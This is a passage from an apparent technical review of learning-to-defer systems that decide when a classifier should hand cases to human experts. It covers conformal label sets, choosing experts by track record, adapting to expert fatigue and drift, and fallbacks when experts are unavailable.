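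The guarantee holds for any classifier as long as new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases, but a bad classifier produces large sets that are of little use. The guarantee is an average over all cases, and *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) warns that people often misread it as applying to a specific set. For example, a system with 90% coverage could include the true label 91% of the time for common moles and 50% of the time for a rare cancer.

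This simple score can also produce empty sets. If 1 − q is above one half, no two labels can both reach it, so every set has at most one label and an expert never has several to tell apart. To get sets of several labels from an accurate classifier, α usually has to be smaller than the classifier's error rate. In Bary and colleagues' September 2025 tests on CIFAR-10H, the best values of α were between 0.4% and 1.4%, while the classifiers were wrong on 6% to 8% of images. Those tests left at most 1,000 images for calibration. With 1,000 images and α = 0.4%, q is the fourth-largest calibration score, so a few unusual photographs can shift the threshold.

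Adaptive prediction sets (APS) use a different score, adding labels from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a threshold. This helps with the simple score's tendency to cover hard groups of cases too rarely and easy ones too often.

### From a set of labels to an expert

For each expert, the system keeps a record of past answers with the true labels. Bary and colleagues call their measure of how well an expert separates the labels in a set Γ "segregativity":

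segregativity = (cases in Γ that the expert got right) / (cases in Γ that the expert also gave a label in Γ)

A case is "in Γ" here if its true label is in Γ. Segregativity can also be calculated from the expert's confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the expert gave each answer for each true label. It is the accuracy within the smaller table that contains only the rows and columns for labels in Γ.

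Suppose the set is {cat, dog} and two experts are available:

| Expert | Accuracy on all cases | Right on cat versus dog | Segregativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 85% | 30 of 40 | 75% |
| Second | 70% | 38 of 40 | 95% |

The second expert gets the case despite being less accurate overall. If the classifier were so uncertain that the set contained every label, segregativity would equal overall accuracy and the first expert would get the case. The method therefore favours specialists when the classifier has narrowed down the labels, and generalists otherwise.

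An expert with no relevant cases scores zero. Experts with short records often tie, and the hospital can then choose the one who is more accurate overall or costs less. If the simple score gives an empty set, the case goes to the most accurate expert overall. With APS, an empty set usually means the classifier is extremely confident, so the system accepts its answer.

### Where the score can mislead

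Segregativity leaves out every case where the expert's answer was outside the set. Suppose the second expert's record actually contained 60 cats and dogs, and the expert called 20 of them deer or frogs. The score would still be 38 out of 40, but the expert would have been right on only 63% of the cats and dogs. The first expert would be the better choice if they never made that kind of mistake.

The hospital could avoid this by letting the expert choose only among the labels in the set. Bary and colleagues cite work by Straitouri and colleagues (2023) in which this restriction made experts more accurate. The CIFAR-10H workers, however, chose from all ten categories.

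The score also doesn't account for the length of a record, so an expert with one right answer out of one outranks an expert with 38 out of 40. *PLACO* (2026), which presents another method for choosing people to consult, estimates confusion matrices with a Dirichlet prior, which extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes. Here, a prior worth eight right answers and two wrong ones would change the scores to 82% and 92%, sensibly ranking the expert with the longer record first.

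Finally, the deferred cases are harder than the cases in the record. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) explains that an ordinary confusion matrix is enough for an earlier method of combining human and model predictions only if, for a given true label, the human's answers are independent of the model's output. The expert must then do equally well whether or not the classifier is uncertain, but a blurred photograph may be hard for both. Because the expert's record includes many clear photographs of cats and dogs, it will overstate how often the expert is right on blurred ones. This makes deferral look better than it is, though it doesn't affect the choice of expert if all the experts lose about the same amount of accuracy on blurred images.

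### Adding and removing experts

The hospital adds an expert by collecting that person's answers on cases with known labels, which doesn't change anyone else's score. It removes an expert by deleting those answers. The classifier never trains on experts' answers, so a larger pool cannot cause the underfitting that Liu and colleagues attribute to having to learn which expert to trust.

The hospital can replace the classifier just as easily. It recalibrates the label sets, which requires no expert answers, and keeps everyone's records. L2D-Pop, by contrast, needs full retraining when the model changes.

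The choice of α is the one setting that depends on the whole pool. In the March 2026 version of their paper, Bary and colleagues choose it by measuring system accuracy on 700 further cases, and they count these towards each expert's labels:

| Labels per expert | CIFAR-10H | HAM10000 |
|---|---|---|
| Record of past answers | 800 | 140 |
| Choosing α | 700 | 700 |
| Total | 1,500 | 840 |
| Time at one minute per image | 25 hours | 14 hours |

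For HAM10000, the record is the same length as the context sets that Tailor and colleagues used, so describing a new dermatologist takes just over two hours with either method. The training-free method doesn't need the much larger collection of answers that L2D-Pop requires beforehand, but choosing α takes another 12 hours of the newcomer's time. A hospital could probably reduce those 12 hours, because it needs the newcomer's answers only on the tuning cases that the rule might send to them.

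### Accuracy against trained systems

The main comparison uses three classifiers to test the training-free method against the trained multi-expert systems whose labelling requirements were described earlier. On CIFAR-10H, the training-free method came within about 0.3 percentage points of the best trained system. On HAM10000, it was the most accurate method with two of the three classifiers. Setup took seconds, while training took tens of minutes, about a hundred times as long.

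The trained systems do better once they have enough data. On CIFAR-10H, the strongest of them needs 11,000 to 26,000 labels per expert to overtake the training-free method reliably, which would take each expert 190 to 431 hours at one minute per image. A radiologist with years of confirmed readings may already have supplied that many, so a hospital might reasonably use a trained system for permanent staff and the training-free method for locums.

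These results depend heavily on generated answers. Each CIFAR-10H worker gave only 200 real answers, so a record of 800 cannot come from one worker's real answers alone. The generated answers follow the workers' overall confusion rates, so an expert who mistakes 5% of cats for dogs is equally likely to make that mistake on any cat image. This matches the assumption behind segregativity and left the trained systems no finer pattern to learn from the experts' answers. With real answers, the trained systems might overtake the training-free method sooner.

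The synthetic HAM10000 experts followed a design from *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2022). Its two "experienced dermatologists" are right 80% of the time in all seven categories, which was chosen to match published accuracies for dermatologists who use a dermatoscope. The simulated specialists are right at most 75% of the time, even in their own specialty. If Bary and colleagues kept these settings for their nine experts, an experienced dermatologist was the best choice for every set of labels. The test would then show that the method defers when it should, but would show little about whether it can find the right specialist.

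### Weaker experts and shorter records

The September 2025 version of the paper used real human answers from CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H to compare segregativity with simpler ways of choosing a person for the same kind of unclear image. The table shows results for one of the three classifiers, using APS and the best α for each rule.

| Who answers | CIFAR-10H accuracy | Images sent to people, of 9,000 | ImageNet-16H accuracy | Images sent to people, of 200 |
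|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, on every image | 92.39% | 0 | 97.51% | 0 |
| Random expert, if unclear | 96.91% | 2,026 | 97.76% | 5 |
| Most accurate expert, if unclear | 99.03% | 5,284 | 98.15% | 9 |
| Highest segregativity, if unclear | 99.46% | 6,357 | 98.56% | 11 |
| Most accurate expert, on every image | 98.95% | 9,000 | 96.21% | 200 |

On CIFAR-10H, choosing experts by segregativity instead of overall accuracy added 0.43 points. The gain was about the same on ImageNet-16H, but there it amounts to less than one image out of 200.

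Bary and colleagues report in their abstract that the method reduced expert workload by up to a factor of 11. That factor appears to refer to the number of images per person consulted, which fell from 49 to about 4 in the best case because the method spread the work over many more people. The total number of images sent to people fell by only 37%, from 9,000 to 5,645.

The CIFAR-10H accuracies are also probably too high. The main experiment assumed perfect knowledge of the experts, but each worker gave only 200 answers, about 180 of them on test images. A complete record of a worker's answers must therefore include many that the test then scored. For example, a worker with no mistakes in that record is certain to be right on every test image they labelled. A hospital wouldn't have this advantage, because it has to predict answers its radiologists haven't given yet.

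A second experiment limited each worker's record to 5, 10, 15 or 20 examples per category, with 20 per category (200 in all) being the complete record. Accuracy fell as the records got shorter, and at around 15 per category the method did worse than the most accurate expert. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the method, because the most accurate expert was still identified from complete records. But the method lost its lead when only a quarter of each record was removed, which suggests that much of the lead came from access to the test answers.

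Short records also make lucky experts look skilled. With five examples per category, a choice between two labels rests on ten cases at most. If 50 workers each had a true accuracy of 90% on those labels, about 17 would have a perfect record by chance. ImageNet-16H has only two to five answers per category from each person, so Bary and colleagues could not shorten those records further.

To test weaker pools, the researchers removed the most accurate workers in steps. With the full CIFAR-10H pool, the method was 0.39 points more accurate than the best available expert. With only the least accurate quarter of the workers, its lead grew to 3.03 points, although its accuracy fell. A classifier that is right 92% of the time adds more to a weak team than to a team that is right 99% of the time. On ImageNet-16H, where the classifier was better than the people, weaker experts made less difference.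 The researchers could remove only the top fifth of that pool, because removing more would have left some images with no answers.

### Skill that varies within a class

Like IFD's skill profiles, segregativity treats an expert as equally accurate on every case with the same true label. Bary and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that a moderator's accuracy on hate speech may depend on a post's dialect. Suppose two moderators are each right 80% of the time at judging whether a post is offensive. One is right on 95% of posts in the first dialect and 65% in the second, and the other has the opposite strengths. Segregativity gives both a score of 80%, so the system has to break a tie. If the dialects are equally common, the deferred posts get the right answer 80% of the time. A trained rejector that recognised the dialect could send each post to the better moderator and reach 95%.

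A hospital could keep a separate record for each dialect or type of scan, but each record would be shorter, and someone would have to know in advance which differences matter. A trained rejector can learn these differences from enough answers. Bary and colleagues argue that their good results suggest such differences may matter little in practice, but the results on generated answers cannot support this because those answers contain no such differences. The September tests on real answers are more relevant, but they did not include a trained system for comparison.

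### What the guarantee leaves out

The conformal guarantee covers only whether the true label is in the set. It doesn't depend on the experts, so it remains valid if they are all replaced but doesn't ensure that the chosen expert will be right.

It also doesn't directly give the error rate of the answers the classifier gives alone. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, work out that rate for tasks with two labels and correct formulas in earlier papers. An empty set is always an error and a set with both labels never is, so the remaining errors must all fall on the sets with one label:

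error rate of one-label sets = (α − share of empty sets) / share of one-label sets

If there are two labels, α is 2%, no set is empty and the classifier answers 40% of cases alone, then 5% of its answers are wrong (2% divided by 40%). With more than two labels, this calculation gives an upper limit, because a set of several labels can also leave out the true one.

The system decides whether to defer based on the size of the set, regardless of which experts are available. It does not check whether the best expert is likely to beat the classifier, so it has the same weakness as rejection by confidence alone. Suppose the classifier keeps 60% of cases and gets 98% of them right, and would get 80% of the rest right. If the experts get 90% of the deferred cases right, system accuracy is 94.8%. If weaker experts replace them and get only 70% right, accuracy falls to 86.8%, which is below the 90.8%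 the classifier would score alone.

Choosing a new α can correct much of this. In the tests with weaker pools, the best α rose as the experts got worse, which made the sets smaller and left more cases to the classifier. But those results used the best α for each pool, so they do not measure how much accuracy a hospital would lose by keeping the old one. With the simple score, raising α too far sends more cases to the experts, because it creates empty sets and the system defers those too.

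### Consulting several experts

Other methods use similar records to choose a group of people. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) collects an initial answer from every expert and drops anyone whose answer is outside the label set. It then uses the confusion matrices to find the label in the set that the remaining answers best support, and keeps the experts whose initial answer would have a probability above one half if that label were true. These experts choose again from the labels in the set, and the majority decides. In simulations with real answers from CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H, this beat choosing a group at random. But every expert has to look at every case first, so the method improves accuracy without saving much of the experts' time. *PLACO* avoids the first round by estimating each person's answer from their confusion matrix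 and the classifier's probabilities, and then consults only the people it selects.

Verma and colleagues use conformal prediction to form a set of experts, rather than labels, that is meant to include the best expert for a case with a chosen probability. In a CIFAR-10 simulation, each of ten experts either knew a category perfectly or guessed. When only one or two experts knew the category, a majority vote within the conformal set was right about 90% of the time, compared with less than 80% for a vote among the five top-ranked experts. Unlike Bary and colleagues' guarantee, this one covers the choice of expert. However, the scores that determine the set come from a trained rejector, so a new expert would again require training.

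## Following an expert whose accuracy drifts

Skill profiles, confusion matrices and L2D-Pop's context sets do not account for when the expert gave each answer, so they describe the expert well only if the expert's accuracy has not changed.

### How much experts change

In the mammography study of 197 radiologists that Mou and colleagues cite, specificity was 11 points lower in the late morning than in the early morning. Out of 1,000 healthy women, about 283 would get a false alarm in the late morning, compared with 173 in the early morning. But specificity doesn't count missed cancers, so we can't tell from these figures whether the radiologists were tired or had become quicker to call a scan suspicious. In an older study, which *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* uses as a test case, the rate at which radiologists correctly recalled patients for further tests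 fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive mammograms.

Mou and colleagues found eighteen CIFAR-10H workers whose accuracy fell by more than ten points within a session. Nine had passed the attention checks and nine had failed them. Other workers stayed accurate on the same images, so harder images did not cause the decline. But the eighteen are only 0.7% of all the workers, and a few may have been unlucky rather than tired. A worker with a steady accuracy of 85% would show a fall this large by chance in about one session in 50.

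Accuracy can also change over months, and an AI system may be part of the reason. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence of this, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). It covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced Polish endoscopists performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced a polyp-detection system. The share of examinations in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% interval for the fall: 1.6 to 10.5 points). Because the study only compared results before and after, a change in the season or in the patients could also explain the fall.

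A prospective Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations in the first phase and 27.2% in the last. The seven less experienced ones went from 31.9% to 36.3%, but that difference disappeared once the analysis adjusted for who performed each examination, because three with low detection rates did few examinations in the last phase. The trial can't rule out a loss of skill, because the interval around the experienced group's odds ratio extends down to 0.76, which would correspond to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

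In both countries the AI only pointed out possible polyps, and the doctor still carried out every examination. A deferral system takes whole cases away from the expert, who then gets no practice on them, so it could affect skill differently.

### A rule that depends on the time

Let t be the position of a case in the expert's working session. Mou and colleagues assume that the diseases and scans don't change during the session, so only the expert's side of the usual comparison varies. The best rule is to defer when

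P(m_t = y | x) ≥ max_k P(y = k | x)

where m_t is the answer the expert would give at time t. The system might defer a scan at 9 a.m. and keep an identical one at noon.

For example, a classifier might be right on 85% of scans of a certain type, while a radiologist is right on 95% in the first half of a shift and 70% in the second. A system that ignores time estimates the radiologist's accuracy at the average, 82.5%, so it leaves every scan to the classifier and achieves 85% accuracy. A time-dependent rule defers to the radiologist only in the first half and achieves 90%.

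The system can also use the record H_t of the expert's earlier outcomes in the session, in which case the left-hand side becomes P(m_t = y | x, H_t). The time indicates how accurate the expert usually is at this point in a session, and the record can show that the expert is more or less accurate than usual today.

### Two versions of EDA-L2D

Mou and colleagues' method, Expert-Drift-Adapted Learning to Defer (EDA-L2D), has two versions. Both keep Mozannar and Sontag's loss and change only how the system calculates the deferral score.

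The per-step version has a separate deferral output for each time step, while all the steps share the image network and the class outputs. The loss on a case at step t is

−log q_y − 1{m_t = y} · log q_d,t

Here the softmax covers the K class scores and the deferral score for step t, but not the deferral scores for other steps. Each deferral output therefore learns the expert's accuracy at one point in the session. This version doesn't use the expert's performance in the current session, and it has no deferral output for steps beyond the length of the training sessions.

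The other version uses a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one case to the next:

1. The image network turns the current case into a list of features.
2. The recurrent network combines these features with its memory of earlier cases and with one further number, which records whether the expert was right the last time the system found out.
3. It produces the deferral score and updates its memory.

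During training, the network receives the expert's true result after every case. In use, the system can learn the expert's result only for cases it deferred, so after a case that the classifier answers, the network receives the expert's last known result again.

The printed loss for the recurrent version contains a mistake. The numerator and denominator in its second term are the same sum, so the term is always zero and nothing rewards deferral. The consistency proof in the appendix uses the intended loss, which is the per-step loss summed over the whole sequence.

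### Results when the drift follows a known pattern

For the first experiment, Mou and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 photographs into sequences of 50 and simulated experts based on three CIFAR-10H workers whose accuracy changed a lot. Worker 454 was nearly perfect for about the first 120 of 200 images, then got much worse. Worker 1004's accuracy fell to about 15% for some 20 images and then recovered. Worker 54 improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined towards the end and partly recovered.

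The table gives system accuracy. The time-blind system is a standard deferral system trained on all the time steps together.

| Simulated worker | Time-blind | Per-step | Recurrent | Recurrent, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 90.38% | 93.83% | 93.70% | 93.34% |
| 1004 | 91.51% | 93.52% | 93.66% | 93.62% |
| 54 | 93.93% | 94.86% | 94.84% | 94.80% |

Both versions gained between 0.9 and 3.5 points by deferring more while the worker was accurate and less during the lapses. For the last column, Mou and colleagues withheld from the trained recurrent network all information about whether the expert had been right, which lowered its score by at most 0.36 points. The simulated expert followed the same accuracy curve in training and testing, so the network could predict a lapse by tracking its position in the sequence, and knowing whether the expert had been right helped little.

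Mou and colleagues then replaced the simulated answers with each worker's 200 real ones. The gains over the time-blind system were similar, but the 95% intervals were wide because there were so few answers.

| Real worker | Time-blind accuracy | Per-step gain, points | Recurrent gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 87.7% | 4.5 (2.6 to 6.4) | 3.8 (1.7 to 6.0) |
| 1004 | 89.0% | 1.7 (0.0 to 3.4) | 1.8 (0.5 to 3.3) |
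| 54 | 95.3% | 0.3 (−1.1 to 1.7) | 0.8 (−0.3 to 1.9) |

This replay tests one simplifying assumption in the simulation, that an expert is equally likely to err on every image at a given step. It doesn't test whether the system can predict drift, because the accuracy curves used in training came from the same 200 answers. Worker 1004 lapsed once, and the system had learned from that session when the lapse would come. A hospital would have this advantage only if its radiologists' accuracy followed a similar pattern from one shift to the next, and one session per worker isn't enough to tell whether accuracy repeats in this way.

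The X-ray experiment used a pattern that might plausibly repeat, taken from a study of 117,402 reports by radiology residents. The study compared each preliminary report with the final version reviewed by senior staff. The two versions became less similar over the working day, with a partial recovery around midday that was weaker late in the week. Similarity between reports isn't the same as accuracy, so Mou and colleagues used only the shape of the curve. They stretched it until the simulated radiologist's accuracy ranged from 50%, which is chance level, to 100%, because the drift was too small to matter within real radiologists' range of 69.5% to 88.5%.

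They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that an X-ray with a given finding gets a higher score than one without it. Averaged over 14 findings in CheXpert, AUROC rose from 0.792 for the time-blind system to 0.837 for the per-step version and 0.836 for the recurrent one. With a second curve, from residents in the emergency department, it rose from 0.774 to 0.807 and 0.806, respectively. The gains were largest on findings the classifier handled badly, such as fractures, where AUROC went from 0.736 to 0.809. These results are for a radiologist far more erratic than the ones in the data.

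Mou and colleagues simulated the drift in their hate-speech experiment. The system classified tweets, in sequences of ten, as hate speech, offensive or neither, and the classifier alone was right about 88% of the time. One moderator's accuracy fell steadily from 100% to 55%, another's rose during a warm-up period and then fell with fatigue, and a third's rose with practice from 65% to about 94%. The recurrent version raised accuracy by 1.35, 1.33 and 0.88 points respectively, and the per-step version by 0.92, 1.22 and 0.40. The improving moderator is a useful case because a system that only looks for fatigue would miss the improvement.

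### Drift that training did not include

Mou and colleagues also changed the expert's behaviour after training. In one test, they lowered the simulated CIFAR-10 workers' accuracy by up to 15 points for five consecutive images, at various places in the sequence. The table shows how many points each version gained over the time-blind system on those five images.

| Worker | Per-step, no dip | Per-step, 15-point dip | Recurrent, no dip | Recurrent, 15-point dip |
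|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 3.44 | 2.80 | 3.33 | 2.43 |
| 1004 | 2.01 | 1.38 | 2.15 | 0.74 |
| 54 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.15 |

Feedback helped the recurrent network more when the dip was deeper, adding 0.58, 0.39 and 0.20 points for the three workers with a 15-point dip. But the per-step version, which receives no feedback, did as well or better in every case. So the feedback made up for only part of the recurrent network's greater sensitivity to the dip.

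Another test extended the sequences from 50 images to 60, with the worker's accuracy held at or near its last value. The per-step version reused its final deferral output for the extra images and beat the time-blind system in every case. The recurrent network did well with worker 454 but fell behind the time-blind system in some of the other cases, including by 1.58 points when worker 54's accuracy fell by ten points. A hospital whose shifts sometimes overrun would be safer with the simpler per-step version.

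Feedback may also arrive late or contain errors. For worker 454, the contribution of feedback on the original curve fell from 0.36 points to 0.15 when outcomes arrived only every ten images, and to 0.27 when 30% of outcomes were wrong. These contributions are small and uncertain, with a standard error of 0.21 on the original 0.36.

### How many outcomes it takes to notice a fall

Feedback helps so little partly because individual outcomes are weak evidence of a drop in accuracy, since even accurate experts make some mistakes and tired ones still get most cases right. If an expert's accuracy may have fallen from 90% to 80%, one wrong answer doubles the odds that it has, and one right answer lowers them by about a ninth.

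A hospital that knows an expert's usual accuracy, a, and wants to detect a fall to b needs roughly

n = [ (1.645 · √(a(1 − a)) + 0.842 · √(b(1 − b))) / (a − b) ]²

verified outcomes. The two constants correspond to a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. Only deferred cases produce outcomes, so the system has to process many more cases than that.

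| Fall in accuracy | Verified outcomes | Cases if it defers 30% | Cases if it defers 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 20 | 67 | 400 |
| 90% to 80% | 69 | 230 | 1,380 |
| 90% to 85% | 253 | 843 | 5,060 |

At 100 cases a day, a system that defers 30% of them would need more than two days to detect a ten-point fall in the expert's accuracy, and one that defers 5% would need two weeks. That is soon enough to catch a loss of skill over several months, but too slow to follow fatigue within a shift. To follow fatigue, the hospital has to combine outcomes from many shifts and learn the usual pattern, as EDA-L2D does in training.

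These are minimum figures. They assume a single test, done at a time fixed in advance. A hospital that checked after every case would need a stricter threshold to avoid frequent false alarms. The figures also assume that someone confirms each diagnosis soon, but confirmation can take weeks if it depends on a biopsy or a follow-up scan. Finally, they assume that the deferred cases stay equally difficult. If the system starts to defer only the hardest scans, the radiologist's measured accuracy will fall even though their skill has not changed.

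### When deferral itself tires the expert

In EDA-L2D, the expert tires as the session goes on, whatever the system does. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* introduces FALCON, a method in which the expert tires only by reading cases. Each deferral then affects the expert's accuracy on later cases, so the system may do better to save the expert for cases that need them more.

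Suppose two scans remain, and the radiologist would be right on 95% of first readings but only 75% of second ones. The classifier has a 90% chance of being right on the first scan and 60% on the second. A system that considered each scan separately would defer both, because the radiologist is more likely to be right each time, and the expected number of correct answers would be 1.70. If the classifier read the first scan instead, the second would be the radiologist's first reading, and the expected number would rise to 1.85.

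In general, let w(r) be the expert's accuracy after r readings, c(x) the classifier's chance of being right, and V(r) the number of right answers the system can expect on the remaining cases. If there is no limit on how often it can defer, the best rule is to defer when

w(r) − c(x) ≥ V(r) − V(r + 1)

The right-hand side is the future loss from one more reading. In the example it is 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20, which is more than the 0.05 gained by deferring the first scan. The loss can be negative early in a session, if the expert is still warming up.

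FALCON's simulated experts have both phases. For a session of L cases, accuracy first rises from w_0 to a peak and then falls towards a floor:

w(r) = w_0 + (w_peak − w_0) · (r / aL)² up to r = aL

w(r) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp[k(r − bL)]) after that

Here a sets when accuracy peaks, b sets when the decline is half complete, and k sets how steep the decline is. One of the illustrated experts starts at 90%, peaks at 100% after 5% of the session and falls to 85% after 37.5% of it, on the way to a floor of 70%. The two formulas don't always give the same accuracy at the point where one phase ends and the next begins. With some of the permitted settings for 100-case sessions, accuracy drops there by up to about 23 points from one reading to the next, which wouldn't happen with a real person.

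The system learns its policy by reinforcement learning, trying out decisions over many simulated sessions and adjusting them according to the results. It gets one point for each right answer and a penalty if the number of deferrals falls outside a set range. The penalty grows until the policy stays within the range. The system bases each decision on the current image, the number of cases the expert has read so far and a memory of the session. It doesn't use the expert's results, so it can work where the correct answers arrive late, but it can't tell an expert who tires quickly from one who doesn't. Training on many random fatigue curves is meant to produce a policy that suits most experts reasonably well.

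The researchers tested FALCON on four image datasets, including Chaoyang's colon slides and the MiceBone microscope images, and averaged accuracy over all levels of coverage. It beat the best of four earlier methods, among them L2D-Pop and EA-L2D, by 0.9 to 3.0 points. All four assume that the expert's accuracy is constant. On CIFAR-100, when the expert's accuracy fell from over 90% to under 50% within 80 steps, FALCON's lead was 5.0 points if the methods had trained on that pattern and 4.2 if they hadn't. When the expert stayed above 80%, its lead was 0.8 and 2.5 points respectively. Some of the advantage may therefore come from how FALCON is trained rather than from its allowance for fatigue. Neither set of experiments compares FALCON with EDA-L2D.

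FALCON also did best when the simulated expert followed the real decline from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. The researchers took only the curve from mammography and applied it to random errors on colon slides. In all the tests, every reading is equally tiring and the expert never recovers during a session. Both assumptions matter for deferral, because a system that keeps the easy scans leaves the radiologist with an unbroken run of hard ones. The right method for a hospital depends on what causes the decline. If radiologists tire because of the hour, giving them fewer cases in the morning won't keep them fresh for the afternoon. FALCON also has no term for practice, so it wouldn't penalize a policy that gave a radiologist so little work that their skill declined over the following months.

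### Experts the system has stopped consulting

A system that stops deferring to an expert whose accuracy has declined may miss the expert's recovery. If a radiologist's accuracy on some type of scan falls to 70% and the classifier's is 85%, the system should stop deferring those scans. It then no longer observes how the radiologist performs on them. If the radiologist later recovers to 95%, the system will keep the scans and get ten more wrong in every hundred than the radiologist would, and its records won't show the difference. EDA-L2D's recurrent network is open to this problem because it keeps using the last result it observed, which may well have been a mistake. The per-step version is less exposed. If it has learned that radiologists do better after lunch, it will start deferring again after lunch without evidence that this radiologist has improved. But it can't respond to a recovery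 that isn't part of the usual pattern. Mou and colleagues suggest a form of exploration, in which the system occasionally defers a case to check the expert's current accuracy.

A similar problem can arise even when the expert has not changed. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) study systems that learn to correct an expert's answers before using them. A weather model that always forecasts too high becomes useful once the system has learned to subtract the bias. Until then, the model's errors make it look like a waste of money, and if the system stops consulting it, the system gets no new direct data for learning the correction. Part of their solution is to learn a second correction from all the experts together, so that data from one expert can help correct another.

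Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2026) make fuller use of that idea in *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models*, which presents a method called L2D-SLDS. The task is to forecast a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, and the experts are other forecasting models rather than people. At each step, the system either issues its own forecast or uses one expert's for a fee. It picks the option with the lowest expected squared error plus any fee.

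The method assumes that hidden quantities, called states, determine what the experts do. A shared state g affects all of them, each expert k has a private state u_k, and a hidden regime z, such as ordinary or unusual weather, controls how these states change:

g_t = A_z · g_(t−1) + noise

u_(t,k) = B_z · u_(t−1,k) + noise

d_(t,k) = ψ_t · (Γ_k · g_t + u_(t,k)) + noise

The last line describes d, the difference between expert k's forecast and a fixed reference forecast. Here ψ_t describes the current case, and Γ_k sets how strongly the shared state affects expert k. The system learns these relationships from an archive in which every available expert made a forecast each time.

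Because the experts share a state, consulting one of them provides information about the rest. If expert k's difference turns out to be d_k when the system expected μ_k, its expectation for another expert j changes to

μ_j + (σ_jk / σ_kk) · (d_k − μ_k)

where σ_jk is the covariance between the two experts and σ_kk is the variance for expert k. Take two equally variable forecasters with a correlation of 0.8. If the first comes in three degrees higher than expected, the system raises its expectation for the second by 2.4 degrees, and its uncertainty about the second, measured as variance, falls by 64%. This applies even if the second is unavailable.

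A new expert can join without any refitting of the existing ones. The operator supplies a value of Γ for the newcomer, a noise level for each regime and a starting guess for the private state, and the system immediately applies its current estimate of the shared state. The supplied values stay fixed during use, so if they are wrong, only the private state can compensate. L2D-SLDS therefore does not specify how to find out what a new expert is like, which is the purpose of a context set. The experiments included pools of up to 64 experts, but the archive covered all of them from the start.

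Montreuil and colleagues tested what happens when experts leave and come back by withdrawing three of the four forecasters in turn, each for 15% of the test period. On two of three real datasets, their system, L2D-SLDS, had slightly lower costs if it kept updating its estimate of an absent forecaster than if it reset the estimate when that forecaster returned. The difference was mostly in the first 20 steps after a return, when the cost was 1.73 with updating and 1.99 with resetting on one dataset, and 1.77 and 1.86 on the other. When no forecaster was withdrawn, L2D-SLDS had the lowest cost of nine methods on all three datasets, by 1% to 10%.

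For human experts, this would solve only part of the blind-spot problem. If a new scanner made every radiologist less accurate, the results of one would help the system judge the others. But if one radiologist improved after a good night's sleep, the others' results would not reveal it. The method also needs the true answer after every case and an archive in which all the experts judged the same cases. Weather data easily meet both conditions, but few hospitals could meet them.

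### Who else might use the records

Every method that tracks an expert's accuracy from past outcomes needs a dated record of that person's mistakes. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use such records to monitor individual workers, and say that the system should use them only to decide when to defer. They also mention that a system could use measurements of the expert's physical state, which would be even more intrusive. Once deployed, FALCON, by contrast, needs only a count of the cases the expert has read, which most hospitals already have.

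The records would also be easy to misread. At 30 deferred scans a day, a radiologist with a constant accuracy of 90% would score 80% or lower about one day in fourteen by chance. The deferred scans are also the ones the classifier found difficult, so even a long record would make the radiologist look less accurate than they are across ordinary work. An error of this kind in the deferral rule makes the system somewhat less accurate, but a radiologist could lose their job over the same error in a performance review.

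## When the expert is absent

A deferral system also needs a fallback, a rule for what to do with a case it would have deferred when the expert cannot take it. The right fallback depends on why the expert is missing:

- Nobody is available, for example overnight. The classifier can answer, the case can wait, or the hospital can take a default action such as calling the patient back for another scan.
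- One of several experts is away. The case can go to a colleague.
- The experts are at work but have more cases than they can read. The system then has to choose which cases get their time.

### Choosing a fallback

In the example of 1,000 cases, the system defers the 300 hard ones to expert A. If A is away, the system's accuracy depends on who takes those cases.

| Who answers the 300 hard cases | Errors on them | System accuracy |
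|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 30 | 94.2% |
| A backup who is right on 80% of them | 60 | 91.2% |
| The classifier | 90 | 88.2% |
| Expert B, who is right on 60% of them | 120 | 85.2% |

Letting the classifier answer in A's place lowers system accuracy by

E[ r(x) · (p_A(x) − c(x)) ]

The loss is the share of cases deferred multiplied by A's average advantage over the classifier on those cases, which here is 30% times 20 points, or 6.0 points. A system that defers more can lose more, and systems trained on little data tend to defer more. With a simulated expert who knew five CIFAR-10 categories, Mozannar and Sontag's system deferred 29% of the test images after training on 50,000 images, and 74% after training on 1,000.

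The classifier is an acceptable fallback when the answer can't wait and its accuracy on the deferred cases is good enough. The hospital should check that accuracy separately, because errors on the deferred cases triple even though overall accuracy falls only from 94.2% to 88.2%.

A colleague is a good fallback only if they are more likely to be right than the classifier. In the table, this is true of the backup but not of expert B. A multi-expert system can in theory make this choice without retraining, by ignoring the absent expert's deferral score and picking the option with the highest remaining score. This works only if the remaining scores rank the other options correctly.

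PiCCE doesn't meet this condition because it rewards only one correct expert per training case. Suppose that on some type of scan the classifier is right 70% of the time, expert A 90% and the backup 80%, and that A and the backup make errors independently. If A has the higher score, the backup is rewarded only when A is wrong and the backup is right, which happens 8% of the time. The backup's ideal score is then far below the classifier's, so when A is away, the classifier reads these scans even though the backup would be more accurate. Designs that estimate each expert's accuracy separately avoid this problem.

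Waiting keeps A's accuracy but delays the answer. If d is the cost of an hour's delay, measured in errors, a wait of w hours is worthwhile when

p_A(x) − c(x) > w · d

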